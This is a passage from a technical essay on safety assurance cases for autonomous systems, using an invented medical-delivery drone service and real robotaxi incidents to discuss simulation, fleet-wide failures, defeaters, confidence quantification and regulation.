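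| Adversarial tests | Give specialists the design and ask them to mislead the drone | How far a capable attacker gets, and with what equipment | How often anyone will try |
| Operators in a simulator | Send real pilots 40 requests at once, without notice | How many they answer, and how often they are wrong under pressure | How they behave after a year without an exercise |
| Rehearsals with emergency services | Have dispatchers call the hotline and firefighters move a vehicle | Whether the procedures of different organisations fit together | The scale of a real disaster |

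Fault injection is valuable because developers often test a function only with correct inputs. If Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had included a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, they would probably have revealed the repeated activations the Lion Air crew faced. For the drone, testers can feed false satellite signals to the receiver by cable, because transmitting them over a town would endanger aircraft.

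Tests with people have the same independence problem as events with many drones. If six pilots each judge 100 recorded flights and the correlation between one pilot's answers is 0.1, the 600 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones.

Rehearsals need cooperation from companies that may not see an immediate benefit. SFMTA asks California's regulators to make companies consult local agencies on their emergency plans. It also wants companies to test the plans in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an emergency, and on the road if an agency requests it. In its experience, companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending. SFMTA says that when a robotaxi is in the way, firefighters try hand signals, then the speaker on the car, and finally move it themselves if the company releases control. A rehearsal could time each of these steps, with dispatchers placing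 as many calls as they did in the blackout.

### When a simulation is credible

Most of the 3,000 trials will have to be simulated. Hawkins and colleagues explain that simulation lets testers start before the system is complete, create rare or dangerous situations, and cover many cases cheaply. They also require developers to justify their claim that the simulated environment represents the real one.

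Suppose the drone's camera finds the landing site in all 30,000 simulated landings, which puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but the simulator leaves out low sun. If low sun occurs on 2 per cent of real landings and the camera fails on half of those, the true rate is 1 in 100.

Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of real tests before running them. For example, it might predict that the camera will find the site in 97 per cent of approaches from 50 metres to one side. In 200 real approaches, the camera should succeed about 194 times. Fewer than 189 successes would suggest that the simulator is too optimistic. The testers have to repeat this in rain, at dusk and in low sun, because accurate predictions in clear weather do not show that the simulator is accurate in other conditions. They can also connect real parts of the drone to the simulation, which makes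 the data more realistic.

A simulator needs less accuracy to find failures than to show that there are none. If a crude simulator produces a failure, testers can try to reproduce it on real equipment. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) cites work in which even low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software.

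The UN's draft guidance on driverless vehicles includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's association, objects that the requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff and set no benchmark for how much validation is enough. The lack of a benchmark is the more serious problem, because it leaves manufacturers and reviewers unable to tell whether a simulation has been validated enough. Requiring the simulation to correctly predict the results of real tests in each important condition would at least give them a measurable standard.

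### Choosing combinations

The drone's position is wrong on 1 flight in 1,000, it loses its link for more than a minute on 1 in 200, and both pilots are busy for about 1 request in 15,000. A single jammer over the town can cause all three within a minute, so multiplying these rates as if the events were independent would underestimate the risk, giving 1 flight in 3 billion, or about once in 20,000 years. Testers should therefore start with combinations that one cause can produce, and combinations in which one failure removes the remedy for another.

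A systematic search can then cover combinations that nobody has thought of. Suppose testers vary six conditions:

- the position sources, with four possible states
- the radio link, with four
- the ground below, with four
- the pilots' workload, with three
- the wind, with three
- the light, with three

The conditions can combine in 1,728 ways. A well-chosen set of 64 tests can cover every combination of states for any three conditions. These tests are for finding design mistakes and cannot establish a failure rate, because most of these three-condition combinations occur only once or twice.

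One such test could put the drone 5 kilometres from its landing site in a headwind of 8 metres per second, with its sources in conflict, both pilots busy and the link down. In this wind, the drone can wait only 18 seconds before it must leave for the site, but the conflict rule lets it wait for 30. If it waits that long without getting closer, its battery runs out 12 seconds before touchdown. Each timer may have passed its own test in calm air, and with the link down no pilot can correct the mistake. Making the latest departure time override every other timer fixes the problem.

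The order of events also matters, and three failures can begin in six orders with any delay between them. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the system always has a stated property, suits this problem because the timers are simple, but the same proof could not cover the camera software. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof is only as good as the model and the wording of the property, and recommend combining proof with testing.

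### Scenarios written by language models

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and random sampling seldom reaches the rare ones. Hodge and colleagues describe a tool, small enough to run on a laptop, that uses language models instead:

1. One model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and writes a scenario as structured text.
2. A separate model criticises the scenario against criteria for that kind of system, and the tool revises it.
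3. A simulator runs the scenario and measures how the system performed.
4. The tool writes similar scenarios if it has found an edge case, or tries something new.
5. An analysis groups the results and descriptions to identify which conditions trigger failures.

In simulation, the tool found edge cases and hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods. It also records which scenarios tested each requirement, which an assurance case can use as evidence. But the scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals, so the drone service would have to add busy pilots, late messages and false signals, and a simulator that can represent them.

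Generated scenarios do not occur in the same proportions as they would in service, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them. If 40 of 1,000 produce a failure, it does not follow that 4 per cent of flights would. The results can still show whether the search is running out of new problems. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next scenario will reveal a new kind of failure as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of scenarios. If six kinds have appeared once in 1,000 scenarios, the chance is about 0.6 per cent.

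That estimate covers only what the generator tends to produce. A model that works from the safety requirements may never generate a hazard missing from them, such as cleaning staff rinsing two sensors. The critic could also reject a strange but realistic scenario, such as hundreds of cars requesting help in the same hour. Using two different models may not help much, because language models often make the same mistakes.

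Under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a faulty part, developers should search for unknown conditions that could cause such hazards. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many may remain unknown, and that in a complex system some always will. A fallback should therefore work without the system recognising what went wrong. Developers can test this with generated scenarios that vary the cause but require the same response.

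### Early warnings in service

If the drones go to a landing site whenever the image check raises an alarm, the service can expect one injury to a bystander about every two and a half years. If that rate doubled, the service would still expect fewer than one injury a year and might not notice the change for a long time. Measuring events that come before an injury can reveal a change much sooner. The collection time in this table is invented.

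| Measurement | What the case assumes | Reopen the case after |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | About 59 image-check alarms a week | 82 or more in a week |
| Waiting time for help | Both pilots are busy for about 1 request in 15,000 | Two such requests in a month |
| Length of stops | Technicians collect 95% of grounded drones within 30 minutes | 5 of the last 20 took longer |
| Overrides | Pilots wrongly reject about 3 correct positions a week | 9 or more in a week, or none in two weeks |

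If the assumptions still hold, each of these limits would be crossed by chance in fewer than one in 250 checks. If the false alarm rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, perhaps because the cameras were ageing, the number of alarms would cross its limit in about 70 per cent of weeks. Having no overrides also counts as crossing a limit, because pilots who never reject a position may be approving everything without looking.

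Reopening the case means the operator stops relying on the affected claim until somebody explains the change. Meanwhile, it might fly fewer drones or keep them closer to landing sites. The operator should set the limits before it sees the data, so that nobody can raise a limit after it has been crossed.

San Francisco had an early warning of this kind six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor, according to SFMTA. The calls averaged nearly 8 minutes, compared with 5 minutes during the blackout, so the delay was already visible on a much smaller scale. The city also says it cannot see the duration or location of most stoppages because Waymo treats the data as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check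 the measurements or whether a company has acted on them.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test of two early indicators for cars that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes and came from SHRP2, a US study of human drivers, so they are weak evidence about automated ones. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither indicator would detect a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance.

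### When growth makes a claim false

Some claims stop being true even though nothing has broken. If the drone fleet grew tenfold with the same two pilots, some drone would have to wait for help about every two days instead of once in five years. The number of waits grows roughly with the cube of the number of requests, because there are more requests and both pilots are far more likely to be busy when each one arrives. A spoofing attack on 400 drones would be worse, because the pilots could answer almost none of their requests. Waymo's confirmation checks, set up for a smaller fleet, failed in a similar way.

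Expanding the operating area can also invalidate a claim. If a new district includes a point 5.5 kilometres from the nearest landing site, the strongest headwind in which the drone can reach a site falls from 8.5 to 7.3 metres per second. Successful landings in the old districts may also be poor evidence for landings at a harbour where the camera's view is mostly water.

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035, so fleet growth will test many such claims. SFMTA wants companies to update their emergency plans when their fleets or service areas expand, and it wants the requirements to increase with fleet size.

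The EU has limited growth more directly. Since 2022 its small-series scheme has allowed manufacturers to register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit for cars that park themselves. Their operating manuals must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating domain. Such a process would be useful for the drones too, if it covered changes to the fleet, staff and software as well.

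### What the UN rules count as reportable

The UN rules for driverless vehicles rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must report individual occurrences and also submit periodic reports. The table combines the rules and draft guidance with comments on them from early 2026.

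| Event | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Somebody needs medical attention | Meets an injury threshold |
| A truck must tow the vehicle away | Meets a damage threshold |
| A crash changes the vehicle's speed abruptly | Can count as a "critical occurrence", but buses and heavier trucks have no set threshold |
| The vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary | Reportable, unlike reaching one in an unsafe place |
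| Remote staff depart from the procedure in the safety case | Listed in draft guidance as a failure to meet requirements, but one proposal would remove it |

According to the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), manufacturers of the heavier vehicles may choose their own threshold but do not have to. According to the proposal on remote staff, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, following the procedure is not among the driving requirements. That may be a correct reading of the text, but if the safety case relies on people, a reviewer needs to know about departures from the planned handover.

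The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the injury threshold could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that minor damage to a sensor can make a modern car undrivable. It wants the same thresholds as existing US crash reports, which would save manufacturers work and keep trivial events out of the data. But those thresholds can miss no-answer states, because a car can block a street while it waits 40 minutes for advice, then drive on without causing injury or damage.

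In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, early safety indicators, and an explicit link from findings in service to a review of the vehicle's approval. Britain suggested considering requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and does not get it. It also noted that the rules do not cover how a system may be reactivated after a fault has cleared. These proposals are for a second phase of work, which the working group is planning for 2026 to 2028.

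### Keeping the case up to date

Burton and McDermid argue for continuous assurance because an argument that was valid at approval can become invalid as the system, its surroundings and society's view of acceptable risk change. Their continuous assurance covers management and regulation as well as engineering, since a company's staffing or a regulator's decision can also create a hazard.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes automating much of the work. Each test result becomes a record of the property tested, the measured value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the version tested. Software combines the records and blocks a release if a record is missing or its value is below the limit. Zhao argues that human approval of documents is too slow for developers who release new models weekly or daily. In a prototype for a system that answers questions from retrieved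 documents, the software blocked versions that broke the release policy.

The fingerprint would be the most useful part for the drone service. When developers changed the camera software, the old version's records would no longer match, so nobody could mistakenly rely on its test landings as evidence for the new version.

The combined results are less reliable. Zhao gives the example of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and calls it cautious to use the lower score for the pair. But if the system needs both models to be right and they fail on different inputs, the pair succeeds on only 40 per cent of inputs. An automatic check also cannot detect a hazard that nobody has written a test for.

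The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects more broadly to regulating a manufacturer's safety processes and documents. It argues that such rules set no minimum level of safety and still depend on individual judgment, even with outside reviewers. Continuous updating adds to this concern, because after 50 small changes the case may differ greatly from the one the regulator approved. But requiring a new review after every change would discourage companies from correcting faults quickly.

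A compromise is to update records automatically but require a person's approval for any change to a claim, a limit or a fallback. Developers can also keep the fallback software separate and change it rarely. If each monthly update to the camera software needed 3,000 new landings, testers would have to run 100 a day. If the landing software and its camera model stayed the same, testers could keep the earlier results and test only whether the update affected the switch to the fallback.

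## Assembling and reviewing the argument

Landing tests, proofs about timers and pilots' scores each support a small claim, and the assurance case has to connect them to one claim about the whole service. SACE's reusable pattern for operation outside the domain is a good starting point. Its three claims cover recognising the boundary, following a safe strategy beyond it and crossing it safely.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to support the strategy claim by showing that they have identified the hazardous situations outside the domain, that the strategy reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that the system carries out the strategy. The Army's Shadow drone had a procedure for returning to base after losing its link, but it flew on to Colorado. Evidence that the procedure was sound would have supported only part of the claim, because it would not have shown that the drone would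 follow the procedure.

### Four states and the moves between them

To cover the transitions, developers model the states the system can be in. The generic model has four states, because a system is either inside or outside its domain and either runs itself or does not. The table applies this model to a delivery drone that is not allowed to fly in fog.

| Move | Example | Assessment by Hawkins and colleagues |
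|---|---|---|
| Leaves the domain, still flying itself | Fog forms around the drone | Higher risk, and should not last long |
| Hands over at or before the boundary | A pilot takes control as the fog closes in | Safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| Hands over while already outside | A pilot takes control in the fog | Should be safe, and ends a high-risk period |
| Returns to the domain, still flying itself | The drone turns back into clear air | Should be safe, but needs verifying if the drone does it on purpose |
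| Resumes flying itself inside the domain | The pilot gives control back in clear air | Normal |
| Starts flying itself outside the domain | The pilot gives control back in the fog | Should never happen |

"Should be safe" is too strong a claim for a handover outside the domain. On Air France flight 447, the automation handed over to the pilots in conditions it could not manage, and they lost control of the aircraft within about a minute.

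The generic model also has a single state for a drone that has not noticed the fog and a drone on its way to a landing site, because both are flying themselves outside the domain. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to draw up a model for their own system, and the drone's model should separate these situations, since the first is the main danger and the second is the remedy. It also needs a state for a handover in progress, with a rule for who has authority if the confirmation gets lost.

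### The drone's argument

The SACE pattern covers only operation outside the domain, but the drone's position sources can also conflict on a clear day over its usual route. The top claim therefore has to cover every no-answer state. For the invented service, it could read: "Whenever drones have no reliable answer, the expected number of injured bystanders stays below 0.5 per 100,000 flights, and below 0.01 in any single event." The second limit is there because one event can affect all 40 drones. Both limits and the test results below are invented.

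The three SACE claims and four more, for conflict, compromise, handover and lost link, support the top claim.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The drone detects at least 95% of position errors over 50 metres, within 5 seconds | 59 errors that testers caused, with no misses | These errors resemble real ones |
| Strategy | From any point on its route, the drone can reach a surveyed site and land there by camera | Tests of the oldest batteries, the route map, and 80 landings with none in the wrong place | The headwind stays below 8.5 metres per second |
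| Transitions | The drone resumes normal flight only when the conditions for returning hold | A proof about the timers, and faults injected in flight | The model in the proof matches the installed software |
| Conflict | The drone leaves for a site after at most 30 seconds of conflict per flight | Recorded flights, replayed with one source shifted by 50 metres | The sources seldom make the same error |
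| Compromise | A false satellite signal cannot steer the drone more than 30 metres off its route | False signals fed to the receiver by cable | Nobody deceives the camera at the same time |
| Handover | The drone lands safely even if no pilot replies | Flights on which pilots ignored every request | The site has a free place |
| Lost link | The drone leaves for a site after 60 seconds of silence, or sooner if its battery requires it | Flights with the radio or the server switched off | The site has a free place |

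The injury figures calculated earlier give a first check on the 0.5 limit. The table is based on the assumptions that every conflict ends in a diversion and that the whole fleet is attacked once every 100 days.

| Cause | Diversions per 100,000 flights | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Image-check alarms, including 5 wrong positions that the check misses | 2,093 | 0.26 |
| Conflicts between satellite and camera | 1,099 | 0.11 |
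| Lost links | 500 | 0.05 |
| Attacks on the fleet | 100 | 0.01 |
| Total | 3,792 | 0.43 |

The total is below the limit, but several defeaters threaten it.

| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testers caused position errors only in clear weather | The service flies only in clear weather until they repeat the tests in rain and low sun | Answered by a restriction |
| The drones run newer software than the tested version | Digital fingerprints tie each result to a version, and drones with an untested version stay on the ground | Answered |
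| The wind rises after take-off | The drone recalculates its latest departure time throughout the flight | Answered |
| Somebody paints a copy of a landing marker nearby | Staff inspect the sites every week, which leaves up to a week for a copy to mislead drones | Accepted as a remaining risk |
| 80 landings are too few to support a risk of 0.0001 | The service needs about 3,000, mostly simulated | Open |
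| The camera is the faulty source in most conflicts, and the drone then lands by camera | The service needs landings with a faulty camera | Open |
| One event causes conflict, compromise, unanswered requests and lost links together | None yet | Open |

The 80 landings show only that the drone goes to the wrong place in fewer than 3.6 per cent of cases. Landing in a wrong place carries a 0.01 risk of injury, so the risk per landing could be up to 0.00036 higher than claimed (0.036 × 0.01). Over 2,093 diversions, that would add up to 0.75 injuries, enough to make diverting no better than flying on. If 3,000 landings produced no such mistake, the possible increase would fall to 0.00001 per landing.

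The defeater about the faulty camera comes from comparing two parts of the case that different people might have written. With the error rates assumed earlier, the satellite position is wrong in only 9 per cent of conflicts, so the camera is wrong in nearly all the others, and the drone then relies on that camera to land. If the drone landed in the wrong place in one in ten of the 1,099 conflicts, this would add 1.1 injuries, more than twice the total limit. The margin of 0.07 injuries allows only about seven such landings, or 0.6 per cent of conflicts. To show a rate that low, the service would need about 470 landings with a faulty camera and none in the wrong place. It might be cheaper to find the site without the camera, for example with a radio beacon.

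### One event that breaks the argument

Suppose somebody switches on a transmitter that sends false satellite signals and jams the radio link. All 40 drones receive a false position that conflicts with the one from their cameras, and their requests for help do not reach the pilots.

The tests behind the four added claims each left something working that this transmitter takes away.

| Claim | What still worked during its tests |
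|---|---|
| Conflict | The radio link, so a pilot could redirect the drone if its site was full |
| Compromise | The radio link, and empty landing sites |
| Handover | The satellite position |
| Lost link | The satellite position, and empty landing sites |

Suppose also that the service has 20 landing places. These should be enough on an average day, when about 15 drones divert, almost always one at a time. After the transmitter starts, however, 40 drones need places within a few minutes. Half of them reach a full site and come down wherever they can, at a risk of 0.001 each. The expected number of injuries is 20 × 0.0001 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.022, more than twice the limit for a single event.

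All the test results remain true, but the top claim no longer follows from them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that an argument that takes hazards one by one needs a side claim that the developers have identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. The drone's argument had no such claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that an argument about two hazards needs three parts, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. By the same count, four situations need 15 parts, and the drone's case covered four of them.

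Multiplying the separate rates of a wrong position, a lost link and busy pilots would have made the omission look harmless, because treating them as independent gives 1 flight in 3 billion. But one use of the transmitter every 100 days causes all three at once on 40 of 40,000 flights, or 1 in 1,000.

The repair is to add an eighth claim that each drone can still reach a place reserved for it, even if every drone loses its satellite position, its link and its pilots in the same minute. To make this true, the service would have to provide 20 more places or fly at most 20 drones at a time. With a place for every drone, the expected number of injuries in such an event falls to 0.004. Reviewers can check much of this claim by counting places and measuring distances, without waiting for an attack.

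Under the eighth claim, all 40 drones depend on the same camera software. If an update led every drone to the wrong place during an attack, the expected number of injuries would be 0.4. The service could install each update on four drones first, but these would probably not encounter an attack during the trial, so the service would have to create the conditions itself.

### Defeaters and the aim of Assurance 2.0

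Listing the doubts next to the argument is central to Assurance 2.0, the method whose side claims the drone's battery argument used. Each doubt, called a defeater, is a claim with its own argument and evidence for or against it. Before the case is finished, the developers must refute every defeater or accept it as a remaining risk that they have shown to be negligible. They keep the refuted ones on file so that a reviewer with the same doubt can see how they dealt with it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also describes a reversed form of argument, which lists the reasons why the top claim could be false and refutes each one.

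The aim is an argument that is "indefeasible", a term from the philosophy of knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for an argument whose developers have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Some doubt may remain if resolving it would not change the decision. For example, the service might not know whether its risk is 0.43 or 0.45 injuries per 100,000 flights, but either figure leads to the same decision. However, the service also does not know whether a faulty camera can find the landing site, and the case is unfinished because the answer could change the decision.

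Each step must also be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the parent claim must be true. If the lower claims only suggest the parent claim, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is either a fallacy or missing a claim. The transmitter exposed a gap of this kind.

They judge evidence by how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false, for example with the measure

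log [P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not claim)].

The drone detected all 59 position errors. The chance of this result is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55 per cent, if the image check catches 99 per cent of errors, but only 0.2 per cent if it catches 90 per cent. The ratio of these chances is about 280, so the test distinguishes well between the two detection rates. The test of new batteries has a ratio of 1 for the claim about old batteries, so its logarithm is 0 and the test provides no evidence about that claim.

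The weakness of indefeasibility is that the people judging it can only consider objections that occur to them. Before flight 888T, few reviewers would have asked what happens if somebody rinses the aircraft without covering its sensors. The standard is still useful for deciding when to stop. If anyone can name a plausible fact that would change the decision, the case needs more work.

### Putting numbers on confidence

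Other methods attach a probability to each claim and use these to calculate confidence in the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a seven-component part of an argument that an AI model cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They think such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and that a complete case would be harder still. For the drone's original seven claims, 95 per cent confidence in each would give about 70 per cent overall.

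Bloomfield and Rushby proposed this multiplication themselves, along with a more cautious version that adds up the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always low near the top of the argument and hardly depend on its structure. Their replacement accounts for how the lower claims relate to one another.

| Relation between the lower claims | Calculation | Example |
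|---|---|---|
| Two independent reasons for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% confidence leave doubts of 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average, weighted by share | 90%, 95% and 80% confidence over shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 90.5% |
| Each must hold for the next to matter | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts | Detecting an attack, revising the safeguards and then withdrawing the model |

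In every case, the calculation also multiplies by the confidence in the side claim. If the assessors are only 90 per cent sure that the two reasons in the top row are independent, the confidence falls from 99.5 to 89.5 per cent.

Averaging reviewers' confidence can hide a fatal weakness in an argument. Suppose the event that strikes the whole fleet accounts for 10 per cent of the drone's risk, and reviewers have 20 per cent confidence in the argument about it and 95 per cent in the rest. The average, weighted by risk, is 87.5 per cent, which looks acceptable. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway built similar counterexamples to many of the published methods for calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates a number until the argument has passed its logical review, where a claim with such low confidence would fail. Their reply works for a claim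 at 20 per cent but is less convincing for one at 70 per cent, because reviewers then need to choose a numerical threshold for treating a claim as true.

Expressing confidence in numbers can help because words are also vague. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. As an example of numbers misleading people, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. They would use numbers to compare two arguments, or to decide where more evidence would help most. Barrett and colleagues found their figures hard to justify, but working them out improved the assurance case. Numbers can also be updated gradually during operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*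 (2026) notes that a defeater judged in words either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, so a slow rise in false alarms would have no effect until somebody decided that it was too much.

The effort needed to quantify confidence in an assurance case is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, compared three methods and found that Certus took the least effort on average, although its worst case was the most complex.

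A simpler score is the share of raised defeaters that have been resolved, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains. The drone's case would score 4 out of 7, or 3 out of 7 if an accepted risk does not count as resolved. But a team could add 93 trivial defeaters, resolve them all and score 97 out of 100 with the same three still unresolved. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's reason, severity and underlying assumptions, especially when someone dismisses it.

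For the drone, the most defensible approach is to put probabilities inside the claims, as in "fewer than 0.5 injuries", and judge the argument by its open defeaters. A figure for overall confidence would add little while nobody knows whether a faulty camera can find the site.

### The Nimrod Review and a reply

Writing an assurance case does not guarantee that anybody looks for such holes. In 2009, an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case for the lost Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). The case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill and care in preparing it would have prevented the loss.

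Hawkins, who also worked on SACE, takes up three criticisms from that review and from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson:

- Confirmation bias. People who start from the claim that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out a false sensor reading, which somebody trying to show that the function was dangerous would probably have tried early.
- Writing the case after the design is fixed. If the drone service discovered that it had too few landing places after building them, it would be under pressure to find an argument for 20.
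- Treating the case as paperwork. A document whose only purpose is to meet a requirement has no effect on how anyone designs or operates the system.

He proposes changing the process and sees no need for new notations or tools. The method has six stages. Developers draft one level of the argument about the hazards, look for challenges to it, choose a response to each, and carry out the responses before drafting the next level. Independent reviewers then look for challenges that the developers missed. Finally, the operator monitors the case and updates it when something changes.

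Hawkins uses an insulin pump to show how an argument is reviewed. The first draft covers three hazards from the developers' list: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge to this draft is that it omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which earlier pumps caused. The developers add the hazard to the list and a claim about it to the argument. They also set up a way for users to report new hazards, because one omission suggests there may be others.

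Developers can respond to a challenge in five ways: rebut it, change the design or the argument, give reasons for trusting the disputed item, make a claim about how people will operate the system, or monitor for the problem in service. For the drone, the weekly site inspections are a claim about operation, and adding a radio beacon would change the design. Hawkins keeps the reasons for trusting the evidence separate from the main argument, because mixing them produces long documents in which readers lose sight of the hazards.

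The method directly addresses timing. If the developers had drafted the argument before building the sites, the transmitter would have been a reason to build more of them. The method addresses bias less fully, because the people who write the argument also write most of the challenges to it, and a rebuttal usually takes less work than a new design. Hawkins relies on independent reviewers to catch what the developers miss, particularly evidence from other systems. He has applied the method only to this simplified example, and nobody has yet shown that it produces safer systems.

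### Questions for a reviewer

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the reviewers' task is to make sure that the developers have done their work and to accept or reject the system. Reviewers may commission their own analyses, but they do not rebuild the case.

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the system stop, how soon, and how many can stop there at once? | "The system stops safely", with no place, time or fleet size |
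| Who could the stopped system harm? | Only the risk of a collision, with nothing about ambulances or patients |
| Which wrong answers would the monitor miss? | One accuracy figure, averaged over all conditions |
| What could make several sources wrong together? | "The sensors are redundant", or failure rates multiplied without a reason |
| What could somebody achieve by triggering the fallback on purpose? | "Attacks are unlikely" |
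| What happens if no person answers, or the answer is wrong? | An average response time from ordinary days |
| What does each side do when the link goes silent? | "There is a backup network", with no time limit and no rule on authority |
| What happens if everything fails at once for the whole fleet? | Separate arguments for each failure, and tests with one vehicle |
| Do the tests match the version now in service? | Results with no version number |
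| Which doubts did the developers leave open or dismiss, and why? | No doubts at all, or a long list of trivial ones |
| What would make the operator withdraw the case? | "We review it every year" |

A good answer usually includes a number that somebody could prove wrong. For example, "Each of 40 drones has a reserved place within 5 kilometres" is easier to check on a map than "Sufficient landing capacity is available."

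A reviewer should also follow one incident through the whole case. For the San Francisco blackout, for example, the reviewer would ask how many vehicles would request help in the first ten minutes, who would answer, and where each vehicle would wait. If the answers come from sections that assume different fleet sizes, the case is inconsistent.

### What the rules require in a safety case

California's 2026 rules require a safety case to cover faults, cybersecurity, AI, operations and remote assistance, and to address injuries that the vehicle makes worse as well as those it causes. The rules don't limit how long remote staff can take to respond, so a manufacturer could apparently comply by reporting response times from a quiet month. A reviewer at the California DMV would have to ask for the response times from the worst day.

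The UN rules also require a safety case, but they largely let the manufacturer choose and justify where a vehicle stops, and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures is still only proposed. Until such a plan is required, a manufacturer could probably write an acceptable case that considers one vehicle at a time. If the draft guidance on remote staff is kept, a manufacturer that relies on remote staff would also need to include their procedure in the case.

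Neither set of rules applies to the delivery drone, which would come under aviation law. The drone service can still use California's phrase about making an injury worse, so that its assurance case covers the waiting patient.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Engineers judge whether the risk from an automated car is low enough, but its occupants and other road users bear that risk. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to document and communicate the reasons for accepting it.

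For the drone, the choice of rule also determines who bears the risk. The table includes only wrong positions and image-check alarms, and assumes that couriers complete nine out of ten diverted deliveries.

| Rule | Bystanders injured per 100,000 flights | Patients seriously harmed per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Never divert | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Divert if the image check raises an alarm | 0.26 | 0.43 |

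Diverting nearly halves the total harm, but it more than doubles the harm to patients. Waiting for a second alarm would reduce the harm from sudden errors to both patients and bystanders, compared with diverting, but other checks would have to catch slow drifts. A hospital that saw only the figures for bystanders would be agreeing to the increased harm to patients without knowing about it.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard how much risk is tolerable as a social and political question. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it makes such decisions. Tolerance also depends on the technology. People seem to accept deaths in cars more readily than in aircraft or trains, and by one judgement they would tolerate only about a hundredth as much risk from automated vehicles as from human drivers.

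Someone other than the engineers who wrote the drone's case should accept its remaining risks. The case could name a senior manager who accepts them for the service and is accountable for the decision. The regulator would decide whether the risk to people under the routes is tolerable, and the hospital would decide whether the risk to patients is tolerable. Each should get a short statement of the limits, assumptions and unresolved defeaters, because few of them will read the full argument.

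Approval can also come in stages, which limits the harm from a wrong decision. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an assurance case makes early experience more informative. If a system has run for some time without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50 per cent chance of running as long again without one. If its assurance case also gives 95 per cent confidence that it has no critical faults, it is likely to run without failure for another ten times as long. For the drones, a month with 450 safe diversions could then support another 4,500 diversions, or about ten months of flying.

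That calculation depends on understanding how the software works, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for it. The drone's timers and stored routes might qualify, but the camera model that finds the landing site probably would not. The regulator should therefore limit the number of drones until direct tests of the model have resolved the open defeaters.
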